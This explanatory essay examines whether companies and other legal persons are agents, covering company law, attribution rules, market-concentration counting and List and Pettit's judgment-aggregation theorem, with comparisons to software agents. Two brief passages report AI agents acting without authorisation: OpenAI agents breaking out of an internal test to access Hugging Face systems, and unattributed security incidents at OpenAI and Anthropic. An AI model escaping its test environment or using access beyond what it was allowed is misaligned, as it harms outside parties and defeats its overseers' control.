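# Companies and other legal persons as agents: counting them in analyses of power and comparing them with software agents

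## What legal persons, agents and players are

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own a factory, borrow money, sign a contract and sue a customer in its own name, and it does so through human beings or, lately, through software. This makes it hard to say who holds power in a society, because when a large company lobbies a government, or moves a market by changing what it buys, it is unclear whose power is being used.

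Between July and September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia declared $2.15 million in US federal lobbying spending, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI declared $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter of that year, more than one for every two members of Congress. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

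In each of those rooms, one person talked to another. A manager set the lobbyist's brief, a board of directors could have cancelled it, and the board answered to whoever elects its members. The spending nevertheless appears under the company's name. It does not measure how much power the company gained, because a declared expense, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautioned, does not show that any public decision changed.

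### Three meanings of "agent"

Whether a company is an agent, and whether the power belongs to it, depends on what "agent" means, and lawyers, philosophers and modellers use the word for different things. The British judge Lord Herschell was already complaining in 1897 that no word is "more commonly and constantly abused" (quoted in Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

In law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else. Kolt takes the definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American case law. Under that definition, a principal agrees that an agent shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. If a buyer tells a broker to bid up to $500,000 for a house, and the broker wins the auction at $480,000, the buyer owes the $480,000. A better word for the broker is *representative*, meaning a person or system whose acts legally bind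 someone else. Economists apply the term "agent" to almost any delegation, and so call a company's directors the agents of its shareholders. The *Restatement* denies that this is "true agency", because shareholders elect directors but do not usually give them orders.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) takes its philosophical definition of an agent from Christian List. An agent in this sense has an inner record of what the world is like and an inner preference about what it should be like, and can use the two together to act on its surroundings. A one-year-old reaching for a biscuit qualifies, although a one-year-old cannot legally represent anyone. This is the only sense for which the word "agent" is worth keeping without a qualifier. Whether a company qualifies is disputed, and the answer depends largely on whether its decisions can differ from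 the opinions of the people inside it.

A *player* is a decision-maker in a formal model, such as a model of a negotiation or a market. The model specifies the players, the options open to each, and some ranking of the outcomes. The analyst chooses whom to list as players. She may treat an oil-exporting country as one player when she studies prices, but split it into a ministry and a national oil company when she studies its budget. The mathematics does not require a player to have beliefs, or even to be a coherent unit.

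The Washington lobbyist is an agent because she has aims of her own. She is also a representative if the company has authorised her to make commitments for it. Most models of lobbying leave her out because they treat the company, or the whole industry, as the player.

### Legal persons and companies

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. It does not need to have aims. Fourie notes that a newborn child is a legal person but lacks what he calls legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. In 2017, New Zealand even gave legal personality to a river, the Whanganui.

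Most legal systems offer a few ready-made entities for joint undertakings. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, list ten for the United States, including the business corporation and marriage, not all of which are legal persons in the strict sense. The most important for business is the company, which American lawyers call a "corporation". It is a legal person formed by registration, usually with owners, a governing body and limited liability. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in the business corporations of all the major market economies: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

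The core of legal personality is a rule about property. A company's assets form a separate pool, closed to the personal creditors of its owners. Suppose a company owns a warehouse worth $5 million and owes a supplier $3 million. Its only shareholder, Ana, owes her own bank $2 million. If both debts go into default at the same time, the supplier has the prior claim on the warehouse. Ana's bank can take her shares, which are worth whatever remains after the supplier's claim, but it cannot seize any part of the warehouse, and Ana cannot withdraw the warehouse from the company to pay the bank. Armour and colleagues call this protection of the company's assets *entity shielding*.

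*Limited liability* is the reverse of entity shielding and protects the owners' assets from the company's creditors. If the warehouse burns down uninsured, the supplier bears the loss and has no claim on Ana's house. Hansmann and Kraakman rank limited liability well below entity shielding, although people tend to regard it as the essence of a company. There is a good argument for their ranking. A company could obtain limited liability by getting each supplier to agree to it. To create entity shielding by contract, every shareholder would have to get a promise from each of her private creditors, and the company's suppliers could never be sure that she had done it. Neither protection is absolute. Courts occasionally disregard the separation between a company and its owners and treat the company's debts as the owners' own. Armour and colleagues doubt that limited liability should protect shareholders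 against the victims of accidents, who never agreed to any terms.

The separate pool matters for the study of power because it lasts. The warehouse and the contracts stay together under one name even when shareholders die, quarrel or sell their shares.

Company law divides a company's decisions, such as what to do with the warehouse, among three groups. *Shareholders* put in capital, receive the profits, elect the directors and vote on a few major transactions. *Directors* sit on the board. Under section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, where many large American companies register, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the company's founding certificate provides otherwise. A board may have a single member, but every member must be a human being. When enough directors attend a meeting, the majority's vote counts as the act of the board.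 *Managers*, whom the statute calls officers, run the business from day to day. Armour and colleagues write that managers start and carry out decisions, while the board checks and approves them and hires the managers.

Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally dismiss any director of a Delaware company without giving a reason, though some companies have electoral arrangements that restrict this. Directors owe loyalty and care to "the corporation and its stockholders", in the words of *The Delaware Way*, a summary on the state's website. The phrase lists the company alongside its owners, as though it were another party with interests to protect.

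The relationship between the three groups in practice depends on who holds the shares. In a *closely held* company, a few people own all the shares and often run the business themselves. A *widely held* company has thousands of investors who each own a small fraction of the shares, and few of them ever meet a director.

The same question about power applies to several other entities that the law recognises. A partnership consists of two or more people carrying on a business together, usually with their own money at risk, and only some countries treat it as a legal person. In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of other people, and traditionally the trustees, not the trust, are its legal owners. A foundation is a fund of property with a stated purpose, a board and no owner. States are legal persons that can own property, borrow and sign treaties. International organisations, such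 as the United Nations, are legal persons that states create by treaty.

### Software agents and multi-agent systems

Until recently, every decision in such an entity came from a human or from a machine following steps that a human had fixed in advance, such as a payroll program that runs the same sequence every month. A *software agent* is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. If a user asks it to arrange a holiday, it might look up destinations, compare prices, drop one plan because the flights are too expensive, and book another.

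Most current software agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. According to Kolt, developers add a method for breaking a large task into small ones, a store of notes that serves as memory, and access to tools such as search engines, spreadsheets and payment systems. The model writes the next step, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

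Calling a program a "software agent" doesn't settle whether it is an agent in List's sense, which philosophers dispute, or whether it is one in law. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like a telephone or a pen. Kolt notes that this passage begins with "at present" and that a number of legal scholars already reject it.

A *multi-agent system* is a setting in which several agents act and affect one another's results. Examples include traders in a market, drivers at a junction, and programs that divide a job among themselves. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's software agents broke out of a controlled internal test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reported that OpenAI called it the first known case of a set of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.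 A company is also a multi-agent system, because it consists of several people, and perhaps several programs, whose choices affect one another. Companies and groups of programs raise the same puzzle of whether the whole system is a further agent, in addition to its members.

### Four test companies

An answer that suits a family bakery may fail for a multinational. The four test companies below are fictional, chosen because they favor different answers. All four are registered in Delaware.

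The *shell company* owns a bank account and an apartment building worth $40 million. It has no staff and no office beyond a registered address. One woman holds all the shares. Its only director works for a firm that supplies directors. He sits on about two hundred other boards and signs the papers her lawyer sends him.

The *founder-controlled company* makes medical scanners, employs 4,000 people and trades on a stock exchange. Its founder is chief executive and chairs a board of seven. She owns 15 per cent of the shares. Each of her shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, so she has about 64 per cent of the votes. No director can win or keep a seat against her wishes. The company spends $3 million a year on lobbying, on subjects she approves.

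The *widely held company* mills grain and sells packaged food. It has 60,000 employees and several hundred thousand shareholders, with one vote per share. The largest shareholder, a fund manager, holds 7 per cent. Nine of the eleven directors have their main careers elsewhere. The board has replaced the chief executive twice in ten years, and the company kept its buying policy both times. Its orders are large enough to move the price of wheat.

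The *software-managed company* sells spare parts for kitchen appliances online. Three friends each own a third, and one of them is the sole director, because the law requires a human director. She has signed a standing resolution that lets a software agent set prices, order stock, answer customers and hire freelancers, with a limit of $50,000 per order. She reads a report once a month. The agent comes from an outside supplier, which rents the same program to 400 other shops.

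### Why the count matters

Writers on power distinguish two kinds. *Power-to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, as when the widely held company's orders change the price of wheat. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to act or to constrain them, as the founder can constrain her directors. Measuring either kind requires a list of who holds it, and a mistake in that list affects every figure calculated from it.

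Counting legal persons wrongly can hide power. Suppose the shell company's owner sets up three more companies like it, and each of the four buys 4 per cent of the widely held company. The share register shows four investors, each smaller than the fund manager, although one woman controls all 16 per cent. Here the analyst should count the woman, not her four companies. But an analyst who always looked only at the people behind a company would miss the widely held company's power over the price of wheat. None of its employees, directors or shareholders can move the price much individually, yet it moves when the company changes its orders.

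Double counting is an easier mistake to make and harder to notice. A ranking of political influence might list a founder-controlled company for its $3 million of lobbying, then list the founder separately for the same $3 million. The ranking would show two powerful parties where there is one budget and one person directing it.

An analyst can also attribute power to a company that doesn't exercise it. A survey of the city's landlords that lists the shell company will be legally correct, but a tenant who writes to its director won't learn who decides the rent. With software, blame might not be assigned to anyone. Fourie observes that the unauthorised actions of AI systems in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have not been attributed to either the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests.

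Software-managed companies make even a simple count of competitors uncertain. A competition authority that counts registered sellers of spare parts will find 401 separately owned shops, all with prices set by copies of one program.

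## Why legal personality does not settle how many agents there are

A company register is an unreliable way to count agents, even though it is public and lists every company separately. It records which entities can own property and be sued, and an entity can do both without ever deciding anything. It also omits many groups that make decisions but have never registered.

### Persons that decide nothing, and groups that decide without being persons

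A shell company that owns a rented building is as much a legal person as any multinational, and the tenants owe their rent to the company, not to the woman who owns it. But if she dissolved the company and held the building in her own name, she would still make the same decisions for the same reasons.

Such companies are common in shipping. *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, by the former UK Supreme Court judge Robert Walker (2015), describes the "one-ship company", which a shipping group sets up so that a claim against one vessel can't reach the others. In one case a parent company had lent its subsidiary all the money to buy and repair an unseaworthy ship, the *Coral Rose*. The Court of Appeal still refused to find that either company was acting as the other's representative. One judge conceded that running a subsidiary on its parent's money and orders may not look like "the most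 honest way of trading", but said it was extremely common.

Walker also discusses *Jones v Lipman* (1962). Mr Lipman agreed to sell his house to Mr and Mrs Jones, changed his mind, and sold it cheaply to a new company that he controlled. The judge ordered both Lipman and the company to complete the sale, and called the company "a device and a sham, a mask". The New Zealand judge Lord Cooke later objected that the company was not a sham. The court had to make an order against it because it really did own the house. Cooke is right about the law, so Lipman and the company were two genuine legal persons, but only Lipman had changed his mind.

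The Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, but it has no aims. Two human guardians act in its name and make any decision about a lawsuit or a dam.

So legal personality isn't sufficient for agency, and it isn't necessary either. In the early 1990s, rival producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, met in secret to fix prices and share out sales. Their cartel could not have registered, signed a lease or sued a member who cheated, yet it affected the world price of lysine. A members' club is a clearer example, since a cartel could be seen as only several companies, each pursuing its own profit and cheating the others to get it. In English law an unincorporated club is not a legal person, so trustees usually have to hold its property, but it may have a written constitution, an elected committee and policies that outlast everyone who voted for them. If the club registers as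 a company, it will become a legal person, but its committee will make decisions in the same way as before.

An organisation can also be a legal person for some purposes and not others. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a club or association can sometimes be prosecuted as an organisation, and the word "person" in an Act of Parliament is presumed to include unincorporated bodies. A club can therefore be a person under a criminal statute but not for the purpose of owning its clubhouse, even though it makes decisions the same way in both cases.

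### Three theories, and Dewey's objection to all of them

Lawyers have argued for centuries about what kind of thing a corporate person is. On the *fiction* theory, only human beings are really persons, and the company is a name that the law treats as a person for convenience. The philosopher John Dewey's *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) traces the theory to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century. Innocent reasoned that nobody could excommunicate a cathedral chapter, since a chapter has neither body nor will. The ban was instead to fall on every member individually, which would be a harsher punishment.

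Dewey separates this theory from another that is often confused with it. On the *concession* theory, a corporation may be real, but it gets its legal powers from the state. Rising national governments found the concession theory useful in dealing with guilds and religious orders. Chief Justice John Marshall combined the two ideas in 1819 in the best-known American description of the corporation, quoted by the historians Lamoreaux and Novak. He called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible" and a "mere creature of law".

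On the *aggregate* theory, the company is its members under a collective name. American lawyers of the 1880s used this to argue that a law against a railway company's property was really a law against its shareholders' property. The theory fits a family bakery fairly well, but it fits a widely held company badly, because its several hundred thousand shareholders change daily and have no say in what it pays for wheat. Dewey argues against the theory by imagining a corporation formed by several married women, who could not make contracts under the old common law. Hardly anyone would have inferred that the corporation couldn't make contracts either, so a corporation's rights can't simply be the sum of its members' rights.

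The *real entity* theory is that an organised group exists, and has a will, before any law recognises it. Its leading advocate was the German jurist Otto von Gierke, who thought a corporate body was a living organism that could itself will and act. The English historian F. W. Maitland brought the idea to English readers.

Dewey thought the whole debate rested on the mistaken assumption that a thing must have some inner property, such as a will, before the law can make it a person. He argued that "person" in law need only mean a unit that bears rights and duties (he took the phrase from Maitland), and that courts and legislatures decide which ones it bears. He compared asking whether the unit is *really* a person to arguing that a dry wine must have the properties of dry solids. He thought lawyers should instead ask what follows from giving a particular body a particular right.

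His evidence is that the same theories have been used for opposing ends. Some writers ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them pay damages, and others did so to give them dignity and resist outside control. Opponents of unions denied that unions were persons in order to weaken collective bargaining, but the same denial helped unions when it protected their funds from legal claims. The fiction theory seems to belittle companies, but it also gave them more freedom to act, because a being without a soul can't be guilty of a wrong.

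This record shows that none of the theories determines a result. It doesn't show that they are all equally false, and a follower of Gierke could accept every one of Dewey's examples. Dewey's own test also has a weakness. He held that trees are not legal persons because they would behave the same with or without rights. The Whanganui River flows as it did before 2017, but its new legal status has consequences because people now have to treat it differently. A legal person can therefore matter a great deal through the conduct of others, even if it does nothing itself.

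Legal personality is only a label, as Dewey argued, so a study of power can't treat it as proof that a company is an agent. But his argument doesn't show that companies aren't agents. The philosophical case for treating some groups as real agents has to rest on something other than their legal status.

### Whose acts and knowledge count as the company's

A company can't sign, know or intend anything until a rule identifies the human being whose signature, knowledge or intention counts as the company's. Such rules are called *attribution rules*, and they might seem to show whether the law treats the company as having a mind.

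The leading case is the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. A court starts from the company's constitution and from company law, under which, for example, a majority vote of the board counts as the company's decision. It then applies the ordinary rules about representatives. These steps settle most questions about contracts, but they often fail when a statute's application depends on what the company knew or whether it was at fault.

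For much of the twentieth century British judges filled that gap by looking for the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 case about a ship that ran aground after poor maintenance. *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971) shows how narrow this test could be. One of Tesco's shops advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the store manager was another person because he was not part of the company's directing mind.

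The directing-mind test became stricter still in a 2018 case against Barclays. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's summary, the person must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant matter. The founder of the scanner company is plainly its directing mind, so the court can convict the company of what she does. In the grain company, eleven directors share authority over 60,000 employees, and it may be impossible to find anyone who meets the test. The test therefore doesn't identify corporate agency, because the company that looks most like an agent in its own right is the hardest to convict, and the one run by one person is the easiest.

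In *Meridian*, the Privy Council loosened the test. Two investment managers, Koo and Ng, had used money that their employer managed to buy a large stake in a listed company. New Zealand law required any substantial shareholder to disclose its holding once it knew of it. The employer's board and managing director knew nothing of the purchase, and the company disclosed nothing. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by keeping its board uninformed. The judges therefore considered the purpose of the disclosure rule and decided that the company knew what the person who bought the shares on its authority knew, whether or not that person was its directing mind.

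On this purposive approach, the answer depends on the statute. Lord Hoffmann, who wrote the opinion, added that a company which authorises an employee to drive a lorry is not guilty of manslaughter merely because he kills someone by driving recklessly. In an earlier case, from 1993, which Walker recounts, a shop run by another Tesco company sold an 18-rated video to a boy of fourteen. The company had a defence if it had no reason to think him under age, and the court judged this by what the cashier could see. It therefore counted a cashier as the company, although in 1971 a store manager had been too junior to count as Tesco.

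Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong, so courts need not look for the company's own mind. In English criminal law this rule applies mainly to offences that require no guilty state of mind. American federal courts go much further and hold a company guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

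American courts have also pooled what different employees know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew large sums in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above that amount and did not. The court let the jury add together what each employee knew. If one knew of the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by dividing its knowledge among departments. English courts have rejected this pooling.

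Of all the attribution rules, this one comes closest to treating the company as a knower in its own right, because it can credit the bank with knowledge that no single employee has. But an agent acts on its picture of the world, and facts known separately by two employees don't form such a picture if nothing in the organisation brings them together. The rule can still hold the bank responsible in that case.

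Parliament has since changed the British position again. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has been in force since 29 June 2026, and Ashtons Legal's *Can senior managers make their organisations criminally liable?* reproduces its text. If a senior manager of a company or partnership commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, "the organisation also commits the offence". A *senior manager* is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in managing or organising them. The rule had covered only economic crimes, and section 250 extends it to all crimes, as Lewis Silkin's *Rewriting the rules on corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains. A briefing on Mondaq notes that the old directing-mind test still applies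 alongside the new rule.

The company can be liable even if nobody authorised the crime itself. The act need only be of a type that the manager was authorised to do or that someone in that position would ordinarily do, according to the law firm Travers Smith, citing the government's explanatory notes. Good compliance procedures are no defence. The company can even be liable when it is the victim of its own manager's offence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026). This may be a sensible way to make companies watch their managers, but it would be a very odd account of what the company itself wanted.

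The rule would also be awkward for a British court to apply to the software-managed company. The software agent does much of what a senior manager does, but under current law a program can't commit an offence, so the court could consider only the director, who reads a report once a month.

Some offences depend on how the organisation itself is run. A company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. To decide whether it did, a court examines training, approvals and reporting lines, which are features of the organisation rather than of any one person's mind. This is closer to judging how a group decides, though a company could have excellent procedures and still simply do what its owner wants.

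The same knowledge can count as a company's in one lawsuit and not in another, which is the clearest sign that courts don't discover a corporate mind when they attribute knowledge to a company. Around 1900 a group of businessmen formed a company to buy the Olympia exhibition hall in London and hid from investors a £20,000 profit they had made on the deal. When the company's liquidator sued, one of them argued that the company had known about the profit because he and his partners had known. The House of Lords made him pay. In the *Bilta* case of 2015, the UK Supreme Court refused to let directors accused of fraud use their own knowledge in this way against the company they were said to have wronged. Lord Neuberger doubted that this refusal was an exception to the general rule of attribution and saw it as part of that rule.

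"There is in fact no such thing as the company as such," Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian*, "only the applicable rules." This describes well how a court works, since a judge can decide every case about the investment managers without asking whether their employer was an agent. But it shows only that the law can do without that question, and someone who wants to know why the price of wheat moved may need to ask it.

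### When the law counts decision-makers

In some fields, counting legal persons would defeat the purpose of the law, and courts there have devised other ways to count.

A conspiracy takes at least two parties. Under the American *intracorporate conspiracy doctrine*, employees of one company generally cannot conspire with one another in the course of their work, because the company and its staff count as a single actor. If two managers at the grain company agree on a price, their agreement counts as the company setting its price. The doctrine doesn't apply in every area of law, and federal courts disagree about its limits.

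In *Copperweld v Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court extended this reasoning to separate legal persons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot violate it by agreeing with each other. It treated the two legal persons as one actor, comparing them to a team of horses with one driver. This applies even if the parent does not closely control the subsidiary, so the test depends on shared interests and the parent's power to take control, not on who actually made the decision.

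*American Needle v National Football League* (2010) reached the opposite result. The league's 32 separately owned teams had set up a company to license their logos, and it gave one manufacturer an exclusive licence for hats. A rival hat-maker sued. The league argued that a single company had made a single decision. The Court unanimously held that the teams were separate centres of decision-making, with separate profits to protect, when licensing their own logos, and that the joint company did not change this.

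European competition law counts agents in this way. Its basic unit is the *undertaking*, which is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status, and may comprise many companies. Walker notes that European law treats a corporate group as one unit unless, exceptionally, a subsidiary doesn't follow its parent's directions. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares, the authorities presume that it has decisive influence unless it proves otherwise. The European Commission may fine an undertaking up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, so the ceiling for a subsidiary with sales of €50 million would be €5 million on its own figures, but €1 billion if it belongs to a group with sales of €10 billion.

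Yet the same group may count as several legal persons when somebody else sues. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), claimants who had won a judgment in America over asbestos tried to enforce it in England against the group's parent company. The Court of Appeal held that a group is entitled to arrange its companies so that liability for future activities falls on one member rather than another. A regulator calculating a fine can thus treat a corporate group as one unit, even though an injured worker trying to collect has to treat it as several. Both counts are correct, because competition law is about who makes the decisions and company law is about whose assets are at risk.

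How much the count matters is easy to see in the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market, and it runs from nearly zero, for a crowd of tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose that four companies each have 25 per cent:

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500

If two of them turn out to have the same parent, the market has three decision-makers:

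50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750

The index has risen by half, although no company has gained a customer. Combining firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, here 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the US authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. An analyst who missed the common parent would have overlooked an increase more than twelve times the 100-point threshold.

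An analyst has to decide whether to count two firms as one before applying the formula. This is easy when both have the same sole owner, and much harder when they are linked by long chains of partial shareholdings. When separately owned firms share pricing software, ownership doesn't settle the question at all. If the 401 spare-parts shops had equal shares of their market, the index would be about 25 with each shop counted as a separate seller, and 10,000 with their common pricing program counted as the only one. By the reasoning in *American Needle*, the shops are separate actors because their owners have separate profits to protect. But if the program sets similar prices everywhere, customers could face something closer to a single seller, so an authority worried about prices would do well to calculate both figures.

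## Group judgments that differ from the members' judgments

Even if legal personality doesn't make a company an agent, the way it reaches decisions might. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that a group that decides by voting can contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Their theorem has become a main argument for the view that some groups are agents in their own right, because a group must sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject to avoid contradicting itself.

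### What an agent needs

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an agent as something that has beliefs, has goals, and acts on the two together, responding to new information. These three conditions do not refer to law or groups.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit illustrates the conditions for agency with a six-inch-high robot on a table among some bottles. When a bottle falls, the robot rolls across and sets it upright, and it does nothing else. A photograph of a fallen bottle will fool it, and it may knock over a bottle that stands too near the edge. Pettit still counts it as an agent, because he requires only that it be reliable in normal conditions.

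The standard for counting as an agent is low. List says even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting it, so it would be surprising if a company with 60,000 employees did not. It is harder to tell whether the beliefs and goals are the company's own or only those of the people who run it.

An organisation has no eyes or memory, so it needs arrangements in their place to remain an agent for longer than one meeting. Staff have to report what they see to the people who decide, someone has to record the decisions, and people who voted against a decision have to help carry it out. Pettit gives the example of a loan. Nobody would lend to a company whose members were free to disown its signature. Once the authorised officers have signed, unhappy shareholders can't claim that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended, because the officers settled that by signing.

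A group that keeps a record of its judgments may find that its earlier votes commit it to a decision most of its members now oppose. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it doesn't want to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, but a majority of its members may now oppose them. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that every group that professes a purpose will face this problem sooner or later.

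### Three directors and a breakfast cereal

Suppose the board of the widely held food company asks three of its directors, Alba, Bruno and Clara, to decide whether to launch a new breakfast cereal whose packet will say it lowers cholesterol. They agree to launch it if and only if it is both profitable and lawful. Alba thinks it is both. Bruno expects a profit but thinks the health claim is illegal. Clara thinks the claim is legal but expects a loss.

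| | Profitable? | Lawful? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | yes | yes | yes |
| Bruno | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority holds that the cereal is profitable and lawful and still refuses to launch it, which breaks the rule that all three directors accept. This can happen because Alba and Bruno form the majority on profit while Alba and Clara form the majority on the law, so only Alba accepts both premises.

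Legal scholars first noticed this *discursive dilemma* in courts with several judges. If a defendant is liable only when there was a valid contract and he broke it, three judges who disagree in the same pattern as the directors will clear him if they vote directly on liability, but find him liable if they vote on the two issues separately.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three people who own the firm they work in consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so every point passes two to one, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

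### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all people alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments, even when every member's judgments are complete and consistent.

The theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge a list of linked propositions. The list contains at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. An *aggregation function* is any rule that turns everyone's judgments into one set of judgments for the group. The group's judgments must meet the same standards of rationality as its members' judgments. A set of judgments is *complete* if, for every proposition on the list, it includes either that proposition or its negation. It is *consistent* if it never includes both. It is *deductively closed* if it includes every proposition on the list that follows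 logically from the ones it already includes.

The rule itself has to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has extra weight.
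- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No aggregation function that meets all three conditions always returns a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The three directors are enough to show why. Let P be "the cereal is profitable" and Q be "the cereal is lawful". Under systematicity, the group's answer on a proposition can depend only on who accepts it. Anonymity then makes the names irrelevant, which leaves only the number of supporters. Three propositions have the same number:

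P: 2 supporters (Alba and Bruno)
Q: 2 supporters (Alba and Clara)
not (P and Q): 2 supporters (Bruno and Clara)

The rule must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "P and Q", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the rule has not accepted. Universal domain means that the rule cannot exclude this combination of opinions.

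The proof extends to larger boards. Adding two directors, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, gives every proposition in the count one more supporter. Repeating this step covers all larger boards with an odd number of members. On a board with an even number, half can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, so the rule again has to accept both or neither.

The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule or a requirement of unanimity. It shows that no such rule can work for every pattern of disagreement, but it doesn't show that boards often disagree in this pattern. Systematicity is the easiest of the conditions to give up, and List and Pettit call it demanding. Directors have an obvious reason to treat "is it lawful?" differently from "shall we launch it?", because the answer to the first is supposed to be a reason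 for the answer to the second.

### Ways out, and how to abuse them

The directors could vote only on profit and on the law, and derive the decision about the launch from the results. Majorities accept both premises, so the cereal goes on sale although two of the three directors are against it. In the workers' firm, the same procedure would impose a sacrifice that nobody wants. The members must also agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A director who is certain that the launch would be a disaster might infer from this that one of the premises is false.

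Voting on premises also gives Bruno a reason to lie. He expects the cereal to make money, but he cares more about stopping a launch he thinks illegal. If he votes that it will lose money, the profit premise fails by two votes to one, and so does the launch. If his real forecast was right, the company has now recorded a false one, which its finance staff may rely on the following year. Clara could also stop the launch by voting that the health claim is illegal, in which case any mistake in the record would be about the law. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) uses this kind of voting to argue against the whole idea of group agents, because an agent is supposed to form its beliefs from evidence, and here the group's belief comes from a member's tactics.

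A single vote on the launch itself removes that temptation, because a director who cares only about the result can't do better than vote honestly on one yes-or-no question. The launch fails by two votes to one, as the majority wishes. But the company has implied that the cereal is either unprofitable or unlawful without deciding which, so it can't tell a regulator whether it considers such health claims legal. Whoever writes the minutes can now manipulate the company's stated reason. A chair could record that the cereal was unlawful or that it was unprofitable. Either reason would fit the vote, although a majority of the directors would reject it, and the choice could determine what happens to the next product.

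The directors could instead take the questions in a fixed order and let each answer bind the later ones. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of questions | Profitable? | Lawful? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| profit, law, launch | yes | yes | yes (forced) |
| launch, profit, law | yes | no (forced) | no |
| launch, law, profit | no (forced) | yes | no |

There are six possible orders, and each of these three results comes from two of them. A chair who knows the directors' opinions can therefore choose the company's position by arranging the agenda. Even if the chair doesn't do this, the board usually takes up questions as events raise them, so the company's official view of the law may depend on whether the sales forecast or the lawyer's memo arrived first.

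Another solution is to let Alba decide everything. Her judgments are consistent, so the company's will be too, but this gives up anonymity and ignores Bruno and Clara. Alba has no reason to misstate her opinions, but her colleagues have a reason to control which reports reach her and to fight over who gets the job. In a milder version, one person decides only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal.

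List and Pettit see delegation in business corporations, where the directors have implicit authority to keep the company's positions consistent unless the shareholders revolt. This describes the relationship between shareholders and the board well enough, but it doesn't explain how the board itself stays consistent. Majority votes among eleven directors can produce contradictory positions as easily as votes among eleven thousand shareholders. Only delegation to a single person is sure to prevent this, and a company that delegates everything to one person has a weak claim to judgments of its own.

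A board that wants to treat all its members and all its questions equally can demand larger majorities. With *k* linked questions, it will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For the three questions about the cereal, the threshold is two-thirds, which means eight votes on a board of eleven. Fewer than a third of the directors then reject each proposition the board accepts, so at least one director accepts all of them. Because her judgments are consistent, the board's are too. But four directors can block an answer to any question, and a board can't run a business if it often has no answer.

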